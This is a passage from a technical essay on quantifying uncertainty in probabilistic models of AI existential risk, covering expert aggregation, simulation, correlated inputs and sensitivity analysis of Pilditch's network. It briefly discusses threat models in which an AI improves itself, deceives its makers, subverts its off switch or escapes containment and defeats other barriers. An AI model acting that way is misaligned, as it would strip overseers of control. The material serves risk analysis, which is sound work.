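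Meyer argues in the thesis's *Discussion* chapter that extraction errors can be useful because they often expose ambiguities that readers had overlooked. This applies to the ambiguous phrase "may intensify cyber warfare", but not to the 20.8%, because Carlsmith plainly states the probabilities behind it and their conditions. A safer system would have to quote the passage behind each number and leave the entry blank if there was none. Someone could then fill in the blanks separately and mark them as estimates, as Pilditch did with coloured entries.

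## What a range around an entry means

Whether a person or a language model fills in a table, the entries are uncertain, and many modellers write a range beside each one. In Pilditch's network, if the implementer does not understand the surrounding system, the probability that a viable AGI design has misaligned goals is 80% plus or minus 10 points (one standard deviation). A range is easy to interpret when it surrounds a measurement. If a plank is 80 centimetres long, give or take one, its true length is somewhere near 80. But 80% is already a degree of belief, so it is less obvious what a range around it means.

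### Four possible meanings

The range may show how much experts disagree. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* compares two hypothetical groups of 100 experts who estimate the chance that someone builds an AGI by 2070. Answers range from 48% to 52% in the first group and from 20% to 80% in the second. Both groups average 50%, but Pilditch has more confidence in the first group's average. This makes sense if the experts formed their views separately, but, as Pilditch acknowledges, their agreement adds little if they all relied on the same forecast.

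A range may also describe how far someone expects to change their mind. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, a paper originally from the late 1980s, Pearl (2013) compares an ordinary coin with one that a dishonest gambler minted in a basement. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads, but people feel less sure about the second. Following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, Pearl attributes this to what people might learn about the coin. Suppose there is an 80% probability that the gambler's coin is fair, a 10% probability that its chance of heads is 60%, and a 10% probability that its chance of heads is 40%. The overall chance of heads is 50%, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. New evidence can widen this range. If the gambler admits to loading the coin but won't say which way, the chance of heads is still 50%, but the standard deviation rises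 to 10 points.

The third possibility is that the range expresses uncertainty about a real frequency. For example, some share of a company's employees would click on a particular fraudulent email, but a modeller who has tested only 20 of them doesn't know that share exactly. More tests would narrow the range. Few entries about AGI are like this, because there is no large group of AGIs to observe.

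Finally, the expert's belief may be imprecise. They may be willing to say the probability is between 70% and 90% but have no view on whether 75% is a better answer than 85%.

Pilditch uses the same notation for several of these. The priors have a standard deviation of 14.16 points, partly to cover the variety of published estimates. The 10% chance of catastrophe without an incentive has a standard deviation of 10 points, to cover possibilities from a severe crackdown on AGI to inevitable deployment. The 100% chance that a viable AGI in a susceptible system has sufficient power has a standard deviation of 5 points, to allow for an unforeseen interruption. This last range is a mistake, because an entry should average over everything its row leaves open. If there is a 3% chance of an interruption, the entry should be 97%.

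### Ranges the network already contains

Pearl argues that a network needs no special notation for the second kind of range, because its tables already imply one. In an example from de Finetti, a football fan thinks a team's chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. The chance varies between 40% and 70%, with an average of 53% and a standard deviation of 7.8 points. When the fan learns that the star will play and that rain is likely, the average rises to 56% and the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points.

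The same calculation works for Pilditch's network. The chance that a viable design has misaligned goals is 80% with system blindness, which is 40% likely, and 60% without it. The average is 68%, and the standard deviation of 9.8 points comes entirely from these central values. The additional 10 points around the 80% and the 60% must therefore concern something outside the network, such as future results from alignment research.

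The width of the range depends on which discoveries the modeller counts. De Finetti warned that a clever choice of discoveries could produce any range. In Pearl's example, a hidden bell will ring if an ordinary coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would move the probability of heads to 100%, and silence would move it to 0%, but nobody becomes less confident in the 50% because the bell exists. Pearl therefore counts only direct causes of the event and, once there is evidence, other possible causes of that evidence. An expert who gives a range for an AGI entry should say what they might learn that would change the entry.

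### Does a decision need more than the mean?

Suppose someone gives equal weight to 70% and 90% as the right probability for an event. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argues that they must then bet as if the probability were 80%, since a shrewd opponent could exploit any other odds. In general, if wi is the weight on the candidate probability pi,

P(event) = sum, over all i, of wi × pi

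The same average settles any single decision. If an action gains G when the event happens and loses L when it doesn't, its expected value is

sum, over all i, of wi × [pi × G − (1 − pi) × L] = P(event) × G − (1 − P(event)) × L

The spread does not appear on the right-hand side. Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually, even when the candidate probabilities are real frequencies, such as those of a die that might be loaded in different ways. The result of a bet on the tenth roll depends on that roll, and the frequencies matter only because they inform our belief about it.

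The spread does matter when several events depend on the same uncertain factor, as the two laboratories' decisions depend on their shared incentive. If the modeller leaves the incentive out, each laboratory's 50% stands for either 90% or 10%, and using only the mean gives the wrong probability that both start. Kyburg can handle this case too, because a joint distribution can include both the incentive and the laboratories' decisions. The range then represents a parent node that the modeller left out of the network.

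The range also matters when someone can investigate before acting. Pearl borrows the example of a patient who, based on the clinic's records, has a 10% chance of stomach cancer. A doctor may want to ask more questions before ordering an endoscopy (an examination with a camera). If the answers leave the chance at 10% and nothing else is likely to change it, the endoscopy may then be reasonable, even though the number is the same. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* similarly recommends using the mean to make the decision and, until then, treating the range as a sign of how much new information could change your beliefs.

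Assigning weights to the values in a range also leads to a regress. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why anyone should be certain about the weights when they are uncertain about the probabilities. If the weights need ranges too, those ranges also need weights. At some level the modeller has to accept either exact numbers or a range without weights.

### Intervals without a distribution

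A credal network is designed to use ranges without weights. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) defines it as a diagram like that of a Bayesian network, but with a set of probability distributions for each variable given its parents. A row might contain every probability from 70% to 90%, without any claim about which is more likely. According to *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, this is equivalent to working at once with all the Bayesian networks that fit the sets. The result is a lowest and a highest probability.

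If Pilditch's entries for misaligned goals were 70–90% with system blindness and 50–70% without it, the probability for a viable design would be

lowest: 40% × 70% + 60% × 50% = 58%
highest: 40% × 90% + 60% × 70% = 78%

By contrast, if the two entries vary independently with standard deviations of 10 points, the result is 68% with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, because a high draw for one often offsets a low draw for the other. The intervals don't account for this offsetting, which is appropriate if the expert doesn't know whether the two errors are related.

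This caution can leave a decision unresolved. If a safeguard is worth its cost only when the probability of misaligned goals exceeds 65%, a range of 58–78% includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the buyer needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst case. Someone who favours intervals could reply that the expert doesn't know enough to settle the question, and that using a distribution would only hide this.

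The calculations can also become very large. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets* gives an example of a simple network with 3^30 combinations of extreme values, about 200 trillion. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) proves that, under the usual independence assumption, calculations are NP-hard even for tree-shaped networks whose variables have three states. Roughly, no known method stays fast on every such network as it grows. People do use credal networks, however. *CREPO* (2021), a collection of test problems for credal network software, cites applications to landslide-like debris flows and military identification.

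### Choosing a distribution

A modeller who wants to draw random values for an entry has to turn "80% plus or minus 10" into a full distribution. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the obvious choice, but it extends below 0% and above 100%. The modeller can move impossible draws to the nearest limit or discard them and draw again. Either choice shifts the mean. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s that crosses only the lower limit,

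mean if negative draws become zero = m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)
mean if negative draws are redrawn = m + s × φ(m/s) / Φ(m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of it. Pilditch's post does not specify how the simulation treats impossible draws, but the choice would change several of its entries:

| Entry as stated | Mean if moved to the limit | Mean if redrawn |
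|---|---|---|
| 80% ± 10 | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 95% ± 5 | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| 10% ± 10 | 10.8% | 12.9% |
| 1% ± 5 | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| 100% ± 5 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The 1% entry is for the incentive to build an AGI that is visibly both misaligned and uncontrollable. Redrawing more than quadruples it, although nobody has changed their estimate.

A beta distribution avoids the problem because it covers only the values from 0 to 1. Its height at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), and

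mean = α / (α + β)
variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (α + β + 1)

To fit it to a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the modeller rearranges the second formula:

α + β = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² − 1 = 15

Since α is 80% of this total, α = 12 and β = 3. About 90% of draws then lie between 61% and 94%. If the entry concerns a frequency, updating this distribution on recorded cases gives the same mean as the earlier formula for combining a language model's estimate with data, if the estimate counts as 15 cases.

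Fitting a beta distribution also shows that some ranges make little sense. No distribution between 0 and 1 can fit 100% plus or minus 5, because an average of 100% requires every value to be 100%. A beta distribution can fit 1% plus or minus 5, but about 85% of the draws are then below 0.1%, and a few large ones bring the average up to 1%. An expert who wrote "1%, give or take 5" probably did not mean that.

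Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for the probabilities in SaferAI's cyberattack networks. They treat an expert's best guess as the mode, or most likely value, because research suggests that people tend to report the mode, and they fit the distribution's width to the expert's range. Treating the guess as the mode rather than the mean can matter, because a beta distribution with α + β = 15 and a mode of 80% has a mean of 76%.

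The logit-normal distribution is another option that stays between 0 and 1. It applies a bell curve to the log-odds of a probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + σ × Z

where Z is a draw from the standard bell curve. The median is 80% if μ = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. With σ = 0.625, about two thirds of draws lie between 68% and 88%, and the mean is 78%. The log-odds scale suits very small probabilities, because it treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%. However, it has no place for answers of exactly 0% or 100%.

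Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit. For these, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with mode m and

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If a is 10 attackers, m is 30 and b is 200, the mean is 55, almost twice the most likely value. Murray and colleagues choose a and b so that the probability of falling between an expert's lowest and highest plausible values matches the confidence the expert stated, rather than simply using those two values as a and b.

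### Combining several experts

Five reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave 75%, 75%, 80%, 30% and 0.1% for alignment difficulty. The median is 75% and the average is 52%. A third way to combine them is the geometric mean of odds:

combined odds = (product, over all n experts, of pi / (1 − pi))^(1/n)

This gives odds of 0.43 to 1, or a probability of 30%. Without Thorstad's 0.1%, the probability would be 66% and the average 65%.

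The average is right if the modeller thinks that one of the five is correct but has no idea which, because it then follows from Kyburg's formula. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the answers are noisy readings of the same evidence, and a reading of 0.1% counts as strong evidence. It gives very confident experts a lot of influence, and a single answer of 0% would make the result 0%. Both methods reduce the group's answers to one number, so the modeller can't tell from it whether the experts agreed.

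*A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* represents the reviewers' disagreement by fitting a logit-normal distribution to their answers for each premise. The distribution for timelines is almost flat, while the one for the last premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is concentrated near 100%. The model centres each distribution on the median answer and matches its width to the spread of the log-odds. Applied to the five answers above, this method puts about two thirds of the distribution between 8% and 99%. The upper end is higher than anyone's estimate because the distribution is symmetric in log-odds, so Thorstad's very low answer widens it in both directions. A curve with a single peak can also misrepresent a divided group. For the task on which participants in SaferAI's pilot split between 33% and 55–60%, a fitted curve would be centred near 48%, a value none of them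 believed.

Users of the model can also put the reviewers' spread around their own estimates. This treats the reviewers' disagreement as a measure of how uncertain the user should be. It may be a sensible default for someone with no better evidence than the reviewers had, but it doesn't measure how much they expect to change their mind.

Fitting each premise separately also loses the connections between one person's answers. Suppose one expert gives 80% for a first step and 10% for a second step given the first, while another gives 20% and 90%. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 8% and 18%, which average 13%. If the modeller instead averages the experts' answers for each step before multiplying, both steps come to 50% and the result is 25%, which is higher than either expert's own result.

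Murray and colleagues avoid this by drawing all the inputs for each run from one expert, chosen at random with equal probability. The resulting mixture preserves each expert's whole view, including their uncertainty, and can have several peaks when the group is divided. In the two-step example, it gives the correct average of 13%. But it never combines one expert's better judgement on the first step with another's on the second. It also requires every expert to answer every question, which not all of Carlsmith's reviewers did.

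## Carrying uncertainty through the network by simulation

Once every uncertain prior and table entry has a distribution, a modeller can use Monte Carlo simulation to see how uncertain the final estimate is. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the model with those values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate could change if the inputs differ from the modeller's best guesses.

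### Pilditch's 10,000 runs

The simulation in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* repeats the following steps for each year:

1. Set the centre and standard deviation of each prior for that year. Both grow over time, while the table entries keep the same centres and standard deviations throughout.
2. Draw a value for every prior and every uncertain entry.
3. Solve the network exactly with those values, which gives a probability for each proposition.
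4. Store the probabilities and go back to step 2, until there are 10,000 sets.
5. Calculate the average and standard deviation of the stored probabilities.

Here are two invented runs for 2070, with the table entries at their central values. If the draws are 72% for a viable design, 58% for a feasible build, 31% for a susceptible system, 45% for system blindness and 40% for opacity, the risk of catastrophe is 2.1%. If the draws are 60%, 70%, 5%, 35% and 60%, in the same order, the risk is 0.4%.

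Solving the network exactly in step 3 makes the simulation more precise. A cruder program could decide at random whether each proposition is true and count the catastrophes, but with 10,000 runs, the random error in its estimate would be about ten times as large.

Pilditch reports these results, with one standard deviation on either side:

| Proposition | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AGI | 2043 | 5.61% ± 2.65 |
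| | 2070 | 31.55% ± 10.02 |
| | 2100 | 58.12% ± 11.63 |
| A misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe | 2070 | 1.68% ± 1.25 |
| | 2100 | 6.53% ± 4.32 |
| The same, given that someone has built an AGI | 2070 | 5.32% ± 3.42 |
| | 2100 | 11.22% ± 6.86 |

The band around the 2070 risk runs from 0.43% to 2.93%, which is one standard deviation either side of the mean of 1.68%. The distribution can't be a bell curve, because two standard deviations below the mean would be a negative probability. Low results bunch up near zero, and a long tail of higher ones raises the mean. The band therefore may not contain about two thirds of the runs, as it would for a bell curve.

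The band includes only the uncertainty that Pilditch wrote beside the inputs. The 43 rows with an entry of 0% have no uncertainty, so they stay at 0% in every run. The arrows and the straight-line trends in the priors are also fixed. For example, an arrow from misaligned goals to control circumvention could raise the risk by up to 44%, but more runs wouldn't show this.

Pilditch told the judges of the Future Fund's competition that they could use the upper end of the bands, which would move many of the estimates across the prize thresholds. The risk given an AGI, for instance, would rise from 5.32% to 8.74%, above the 7% threshold. But a judge who wants the probability of catastrophe should use the mean, because the upper and lower ends are only values that the estimate might take after more research.

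### Why wider ranges leave the mean alone

To find an unconditional probability, a Bayesian network adds up the probabilities of many combinations, and each of these is a product with one factor per variable. Each factor comes from a single row of that variable's table, so no entry is ever multiplied by itself. If θ is any one entry or prior and the other inputs stay fixed, the output is therefore a straight line:

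P = a + b × θ

The numbers a and b depend on the other inputs. For opacity in Pilditch's network, the line is

P(catastrophe) = 0.23% + 2.69% × P(opacity)

At 50% opacity, the risk is 1.58%. If opacity is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, the risk is either 1.04% or 2.11%, and the average is still 1.58%.

If all the inputs vary at once but independently, the mean output still equals the output at the mean inputs, because the mean of a product of independent numbers is the product of their means. This is true however wide the distributions are. A modeller can therefore find the mean by running the network once with mean inputs, and use simulation to find the spread.

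Some inputs can share a draw without breaking this rule. For example, a modeller could use one draw for all eight opaque rows of Pilditch's incentive table, because each combination uses only one of them. But the separate tables for misaligned goals and control circumvention also have an entry in common, 80% plus or minus 10. If one draw supplied both entries, the calculation would multiply that draw by itself, and the mean of the product would be 0.8² + 0.1² = 65% instead of 64%.

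### The gap between 1.58% and 1.68%

By this rule, Pilditch's simulation should have given a risk of 1.58%, the figure calculated from the central values. The random error in a simulated mean is about the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 1.25 / 100 = 0.0125 points. The gap between the simulated risk and 1.58% is eight times as large, so it is not due to chance. Either the inputs' means differed from the stated values, or the inputs did not vary independently.

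The likely cause is the way the program handles impossible draws. If the prior for a susceptible system has a normal distribution with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 14.16 points, 8% of the draws are below zero. Discarding these and drawing again raises the mean to 22.3%, which by itself raises the risk by 11%. Treating every uncertain input in the same way gives these means:

| Treatment of impossible draws | P(built) | P(catastrophe) |
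|---|---|---|
| None (central values) | 32.2% | 1.58% |
| Moved to the nearest limit | 32.1% | 1.60% |
| Redrawn | 31.7% | 1.70% |
| Pilditch's published result | 31.55% | 1.68% |

Only redrawing comes close to both published figures. It raises the risk but slightly lowers the probability that someone builds an AGI. That probability falls mainly because redrawing discards the highest draws for the 95% entry in the build table, which lowers the entry to 93.6%.

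Shared draws are a less likely explanation. If one draw had supplied both of the 65% priors, the risk would have risen to 1.65%, but the probability that someone builds an AGI would also have risen, to about 34%, with a standard deviation of more than 13 points instead of 10. This evidence is indirect, but Pilditch made the code public, so anyone can run it to check whether the draws were shared.

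### Results that depend on evidence

The rule about means fails when a user enters evidence, because the output is then a ratio:

P(catastrophe | built) = P(catastrophe and built) / P(built)

Both parts of the ratio change from run to run, and the mean of a ratio usually differs from the ratio of the means. In Pilditch's first toy example, if AGI is feasible, someone builds it with probability 80%. Learning that nobody has built one reduces the probability of feasibility from 30% to 7.9%. Now suppose the prior is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The same evidence reduces 10% to 2.2% and 50% to 16.7%, for an average of 9.4%.

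The correct answer is still 7.9%. The lack of an AGI is also evidence about the prior: it has a probability of 92% if the prior is 10%, but only 60% if the prior is 50%. The lower value therefore deserves more weight:

(92% × 2.2% + 60% × 16.7%) / (92% + 60%) = 7.9%

A modeller can calculate the conditional probability correctly by storing its numerator and denominator for every run, averaging each across runs, and then dividing the averages. Averaging the conditional probabilities directly would give every run the same weight, even though the evidence makes some runs less credible than others.

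In Pilditch's network, the two methods give almost the same answer. Dividing the published means, 1.68% by 31.55%, gives 5.32%, which matches the simulated conditional risk to two decimal places. Most of the variation in the probability that someone builds an AGI comes from the priors for a viable design and a feasible build. A catastrophe also requires both, so these priors cancel out of the ratio.

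### Does uncertainty make catastrophe less likely?

Pilditch notes that another analysis of uncertainty had produced a very similar estimate of the risk. This was evidently the 1.6% estimate by Froolow, a pseudonymous writer who entered the same competition. The resemblance is a coincidence, because Froolow estimated the risk once someone has built an AGI, with no 2070 deadline, and summarised the runs with a different kind of average.

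Froolow surveyed 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, each time choosing one respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplying the answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% for a calculation that ignored uncertainty. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that most experts overestimate it.

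The argument is that low and high draws do not cancel out in a chain. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a final step at 100% would not raise that product.

*A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* replies that this lowers the median but not the mean. A chain of two steps is enough to show why. If both steps have a probability of 50%, the result is 25%. If each is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other, there are four equally likely results:

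| First step | Second step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The median falls from 25% to 9%, but the mean is still 25%. The one high result makes up for the three low ones.

Martin and colleagues did the same with Carlsmith's six estimates, adding more and more uncertainty to each. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. It fell very slightly because their model keeps the median of each input fixed. When they fixed the mean of each input instead, the mean risk did not change at all. The relevant formula is

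E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, which is zero if x and y are independent.

They also say that the median of a product falls with uncertainty whatever the shape of the distributions, which isn't quite right. Suppose that each of two steps is equally likely to be 20%, 40% or 80%. The median of each is 40%, and the median of the product is 16%, the same as 40% × 40%, while the mean rises to 22%. Medians usually fall in models of AI risk because many of the estimates are fairly high, and a step at 60% can drop by a factor of ten but can't double without passing 100%.

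The effect reverses if survival requires a chain of successes. Suppose humanity survives only if it solves two problems, and it has a 50% chance of solving each. The risk of catastrophe is then 75%. If each chance is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the median chance of survival falls to 9%, so the median risk rises to 91%. The mean risk is still 75%. A forecaster who reports medians can therefore make uncertainty look reassuring or alarming, depending on which outcome they break into steps.

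This reversal needs a different model of the world, like the one Soares defends, in which failing at any one of several tasks is enough for catastrophe. Martin and colleagues seem to suggest that rewording the premises is enough to produce it. But if Carlsmith's six premises are rewritten as negative statements, a catastrophe still requires all six of the original events, and the median does not change.

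### When to use the median

Froolow took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilisations when there are so many stars. The usual estimate of how many civilisations our galaxy contains multiplies several very uncertain factors. Sandberg and colleagues showed that an empty galaxy is no longer surprising once the estimate includes this uncertainty.

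Martin and colleagues accept that result but explain why it does not carry over to AI. The Fermi paradox is about whether the number of other civilisations is less than one. If that number is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, the mean is 500, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. The mean alone would make the silence puzzling. More uncertainty about the factors changes the answer because it makes very low numbers more likely.

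With AI risk, the uncertain quantity is itself the probability of a single event. Kyburg showed, with an argument about betting, that the chance of the event is the mean of its possible probabilities. Using a different average can lead to losses. Suppose an insurer covers many separate risks for $100 each. Each risk is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 49%, and the insurer cannot tell which. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 9%, but the mean probability is 25%, so an insurer who charged $9 would lose an average of $16 per policy.

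The median is useful for a different question, which is whether our estimate of the risk is more likely to end up above or below some level after more research. If the runs split into many with low risk and a few with very high risk, finding out which group is closer to the truth could be very valuable. Froolow recommends spending more on this research and preparing separate strategies for a low-risk and a high-risk world. The reply does not undermine that advice, but it does refute the claim that experts overestimate the risk, because the spread of the runs gives no reason to lower the mean.

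### Inputs that rise and fall together

The mean stays put only if the inputs vary independently. In the two-step example, suppose that both steps are 10% or both are 90%, with equal probability. The possible results are then 1% and 81%, and their mean is 41% instead of 25%. This is the same calculation as for the two laboratories with a shared incentive. In general, if x and y have standard deviations sx and sy and a correlation of r,

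E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + r × sx × sy

Here both standard deviations are 0.4, so the mean is 25% + r × 16%.

The arrows in a Bayesian network represent connections between the propositions, such as the effect of system blindness on misaligned goals. The network does not automatically account for connections between errors in the estimates. If Pilditch underestimated how complex technology will be in 2070, the priors for opacity, system blindness and susceptible systems may all be too low.

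In Froolow's survey, the mean risk was about 9.6% when each run mixed answers from different respondents, and about 17.3% when Froolow multiplied each respondent's own answers. If the answers to different questions were unrelated, the two figures would be about the same, apart from the effect of missing answers. The gap suggests that people who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others. Mixing the answers broke up these consistently pessimistic sets, which contribute most to the mean.

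Random mixing removes insight along with bias, so a modeller who uses it has to argue for removing the correlation between a person's estimates. The modeller could argue that the correlation reflects temperament. If optimists give low numbers whatever the question, the correlation is a shared bias and not a fact about AI.

The same problem affects the curve that Martin and colleagues fitted to the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers. They read it as showing a 50% probability that an expert would put the risk below 1%, yet they also report a median of 9.15% among the reviewers. Some of the difference may arise because a few extreme answers widen the fitted distributions, but they also treated each expert's six answers as unrelated.

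Drawing each run's inputs from a single expert, as Murray and colleagues do, does not help with errors that all the experts share, or with a model like Pilditch's that has a single author. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. They explain that modellers do this because every pair of inputs could need its own correlation, and five inputs have 10 pairs while ten have 45. The thirty or so judgements in Pilditch's network have about 435 pairs.

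A common factor is a cheaper solution. In each run, the program draws one number C that affects all the inputs and a separate number E for each of them, all from the standard bell curve. It then sets

input = mean + standard deviation × (√r × C + √(1 − r) × E)

Every pair of inputs then has a correlation of r, so the modeller has only one extra number to choose.

Applying this to Pilditch's five priors for 2070, with the table entries at their central values and no cut-offs, gives the following means:

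| Correlation between the priors | Mean risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2.8% |

The spread grows even more if the priors are perfectly correlated. The risk is then 0.2% when all the priors are one standard deviation below their means and 5.4% when all are one above, compared with Pilditch's band of 0.43% to 2.93%.

Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and some correlations may be negative. Faster progress in AI could make systems more susceptible while also giving researchers better tools for understanding an AGI, which would make it less opaque. Negative correlations between inputs that each raise the risk would bring the mean below 1.58%.

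Safety measures raise the same issue. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, for someone with no evidence either way, the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first seems. For example, suppose each layer has a 50% chance of failing. If the layers are independent, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. But if the layers are equally likely to be all weak, each with a 90% chance of failing, or all strong, each with a 10% chance, the chance that all four fail is about 33%.

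### A suspiciously narrow interval

A model published in June 2026 estimates a 12.8% probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is narrow for a question on which experts disagree so much. The model uses a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in industrial safety, with threats on the left, the feared event in the middle and its consequences on the right. Barriers along each path may stop a threat from causing the event, or limit the damage afterwards.

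There are six threats, including an AI that improves itself, one that deceives its makers and one that subverts its off switch. For each threat, the model multiplies its probability by the chance that every barrier in its path fails. For self-improvement, the most likely values are

15% (threat) × 60% (containment fails) × 40% (limits on computing fail) × 45% (alignment techniques fail) = 1.6%

The model adds the probabilities of the six paths. With every input at its mean, the total is 12.9%, which is close to the simulated result, as expected from the rule about independent inputs.

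The ranges around the individual inputs are much wider than the final interval. The probability of self-improvement, for example, runs from 10% to 20%. The final interval is narrower because the simulation draws each of the six paths' 23 inputs independently in each of 1,000 runs. In almost every run, some draws are high and others are low, so they largely offset each other.

If all 23 inputs rose and fell together, the 90% interval would be about 6% to 23%, more than five times as wide as with independent draws, although the mean would rise only to about 14%. The right width is probably somewhere in between. Alignment techniques appear as a barrier in three of the paths, and the model gives them the same range in each. With independent draws, the same techniques can be reliable against self-improvement and unreliable against deception in a single run. The inputs also come from overlapping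 sources, so an error in one source could affect many of them.

In the model's own sensitivity test, moving all six threat probabilities to the bottom of their ranges gives a risk of 8.2%, and moving them all to the top gives 17.9%. Both figures are far outside the 90% interval, even though the barriers stay at their usual values. The paper that presents the model treats the narrow interval as a sign of robustness under its assumptions, but acknowledges that the model assumes independent barriers and may underestimate the effect of failures that happen together.

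Such failures would change the 12.8% estimate itself, so widening the interval around it would not be enough. If the three barriers against self-improvement fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 60% × 40% × 45% = 10.8%. But an AI system clever enough to escape containment may also be able to get around the other two barriers. In the extreme case, the others fail whenever the most reliable barrier does, and the chance that all three fail is 40%. That path alone would then contribute 6% to the risk instead of 1.6%.

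## Finding which estimates matter

Pilditch's network contains about thirty judgements, and experts have time to improve only a few of them. Sensitivity analysis shows which ones are worth improving by measuring how much the output changes when an input changes. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* leaves this analysis to future work, but the published tables contain all the numbers required. The figures below for Pilditch's network are calculated from its 2070 values and ignore the cut-offs at 0% and 100% unless stated otherwise.

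### Changing one input at a time

Because an unconditional probability is a straight line in any single entry or prior, a modeller can find the line by running the network twice. Let a be the probability of catastrophe when all five conditions hold, and b the probability when all of them hold except the incentive. Then

P(catastrophe) = 0.01535 × a + 0.01187 × b

With Pilditch's values of 95% for a and 10% for b, this gives the same 1.58% risk as before. Raising b to 40%, the highest value Pilditch considers, increases the risk to only 1.93%. Raising the prior for a susceptible system from 20% to 50%, also the highest value Pilditch considers, increases the risk to 3.9%.

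The slope of the line for any entry is

slope = P(row) × [P(catastrophe | row, child true) − P(catastrophe | row, child false)]

where "row" means that the parents are in the states listed in that row. An entry can therefore be very uncertain and still matter little, either because its row is unlikely or because the child's state hardly affects the outcome. For b, the difference in brackets is as large as it can be, 100%, but the row has a probability of only 1.187%.

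A prior has no row conditions, so its slope is the risk if the proposition is true minus the risk if it is false. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) uses this measure to rank the starting points of attacks on computer networks. In Pilditch's network, the slope is 2.69 points for opacity and 7.9 points for a susceptible system.

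A modeller can also work backwards from a result to the input that would produce it. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011) describes a program, SamIam, that does this. In one example, there is smoke in a building but no report of people leaving, and the network gives a 25% probability of fire. The user thinks it should be at least 50%. SamIam finds five changes that would each be enough on their own. They include raising the prior for fire from 1% to 3% and raising the prior for tampering with the alarm from 2% to 80%, which the user can reject as absurd.

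The same exercise on Pilditch's network shows what someone would have to believe to put the risk at 3%. Only two of the inputs that Pilditch treats as uncertain could raise it that far on their own. Either the prior for a susceptible system would have to rise from 20% to 38%, or the estimate for the incentive to build a visibly misaligned and uncontrollable AGI would have to rise from 1% to 85%. Even if the AGI were certain to be opaque, the risk would be only 2.9%.

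For variables with more than two states, changing one entry means changing the others in its row, because they must still add up to 100%. The usual method keeps the ratios between the other entries the same:

new entry j = old entry j × (1 − new entry i) / (1 − old entry i)

If three states have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first rises to 80%, the other two conventionally keep the same ratio and fall by half, to 15% and 5%. This may not match what the expert believes. If the states are "low", "high" and "intolerable" risk, evidence that rules out the worst outcomes should reduce "intolerable" by more than half.

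### When there is evidence

A probability given evidence is a ratio of two straight lines:

P(catastrophe | evidence) = (c0 + c1 × θ) / (d0 + d1 × θ)

Here θ is the entry, and the other letters are constants that depend on the rest of the network. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, credit Castillo and colleagues (1997) and Coupé and colleagues (2000) with proving this form. According to *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013), Kathryn Laskey was the first to address the amount of computation required, in 1995.

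An entry can push the conditional and unconditional risks in opposite directions. Let θ be the chance that someone builds a feasible AGI without a strong incentive, which Pilditch puts at 50%. The risk given that someone has built an AGI is then

(0.01458 + 0.00237 × θ) / (0.2333 + 0.1769 × θ)

| θ | P(catastrophe) | P(catastrophe given built) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.46% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 1.58% | 4.9% |
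| 100% | 1.70% | 4.1% |

As θ rises, people build more AGIs, so the overall risk rises. But a larger share of those AGIs are ones few people want to deploy, so the average AGI is less dangerous. A modeller therefore has to choose which of these risks to use as the output before asking which inputs matter.

### Which uncertainties dominate

The slope shows how much an error in an input would matter, but not how large the error is likely to be. To combine the two, multiply each slope by the input's standard deviation. If the inputs are independent, their first-order contributions to the variance of the output (the square of its standard deviation) are

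contribution of input i = (slope i × standard deviation i)²

| Input | Effect of adding one standard deviation | Share of first-order variance |
|---|---|---|
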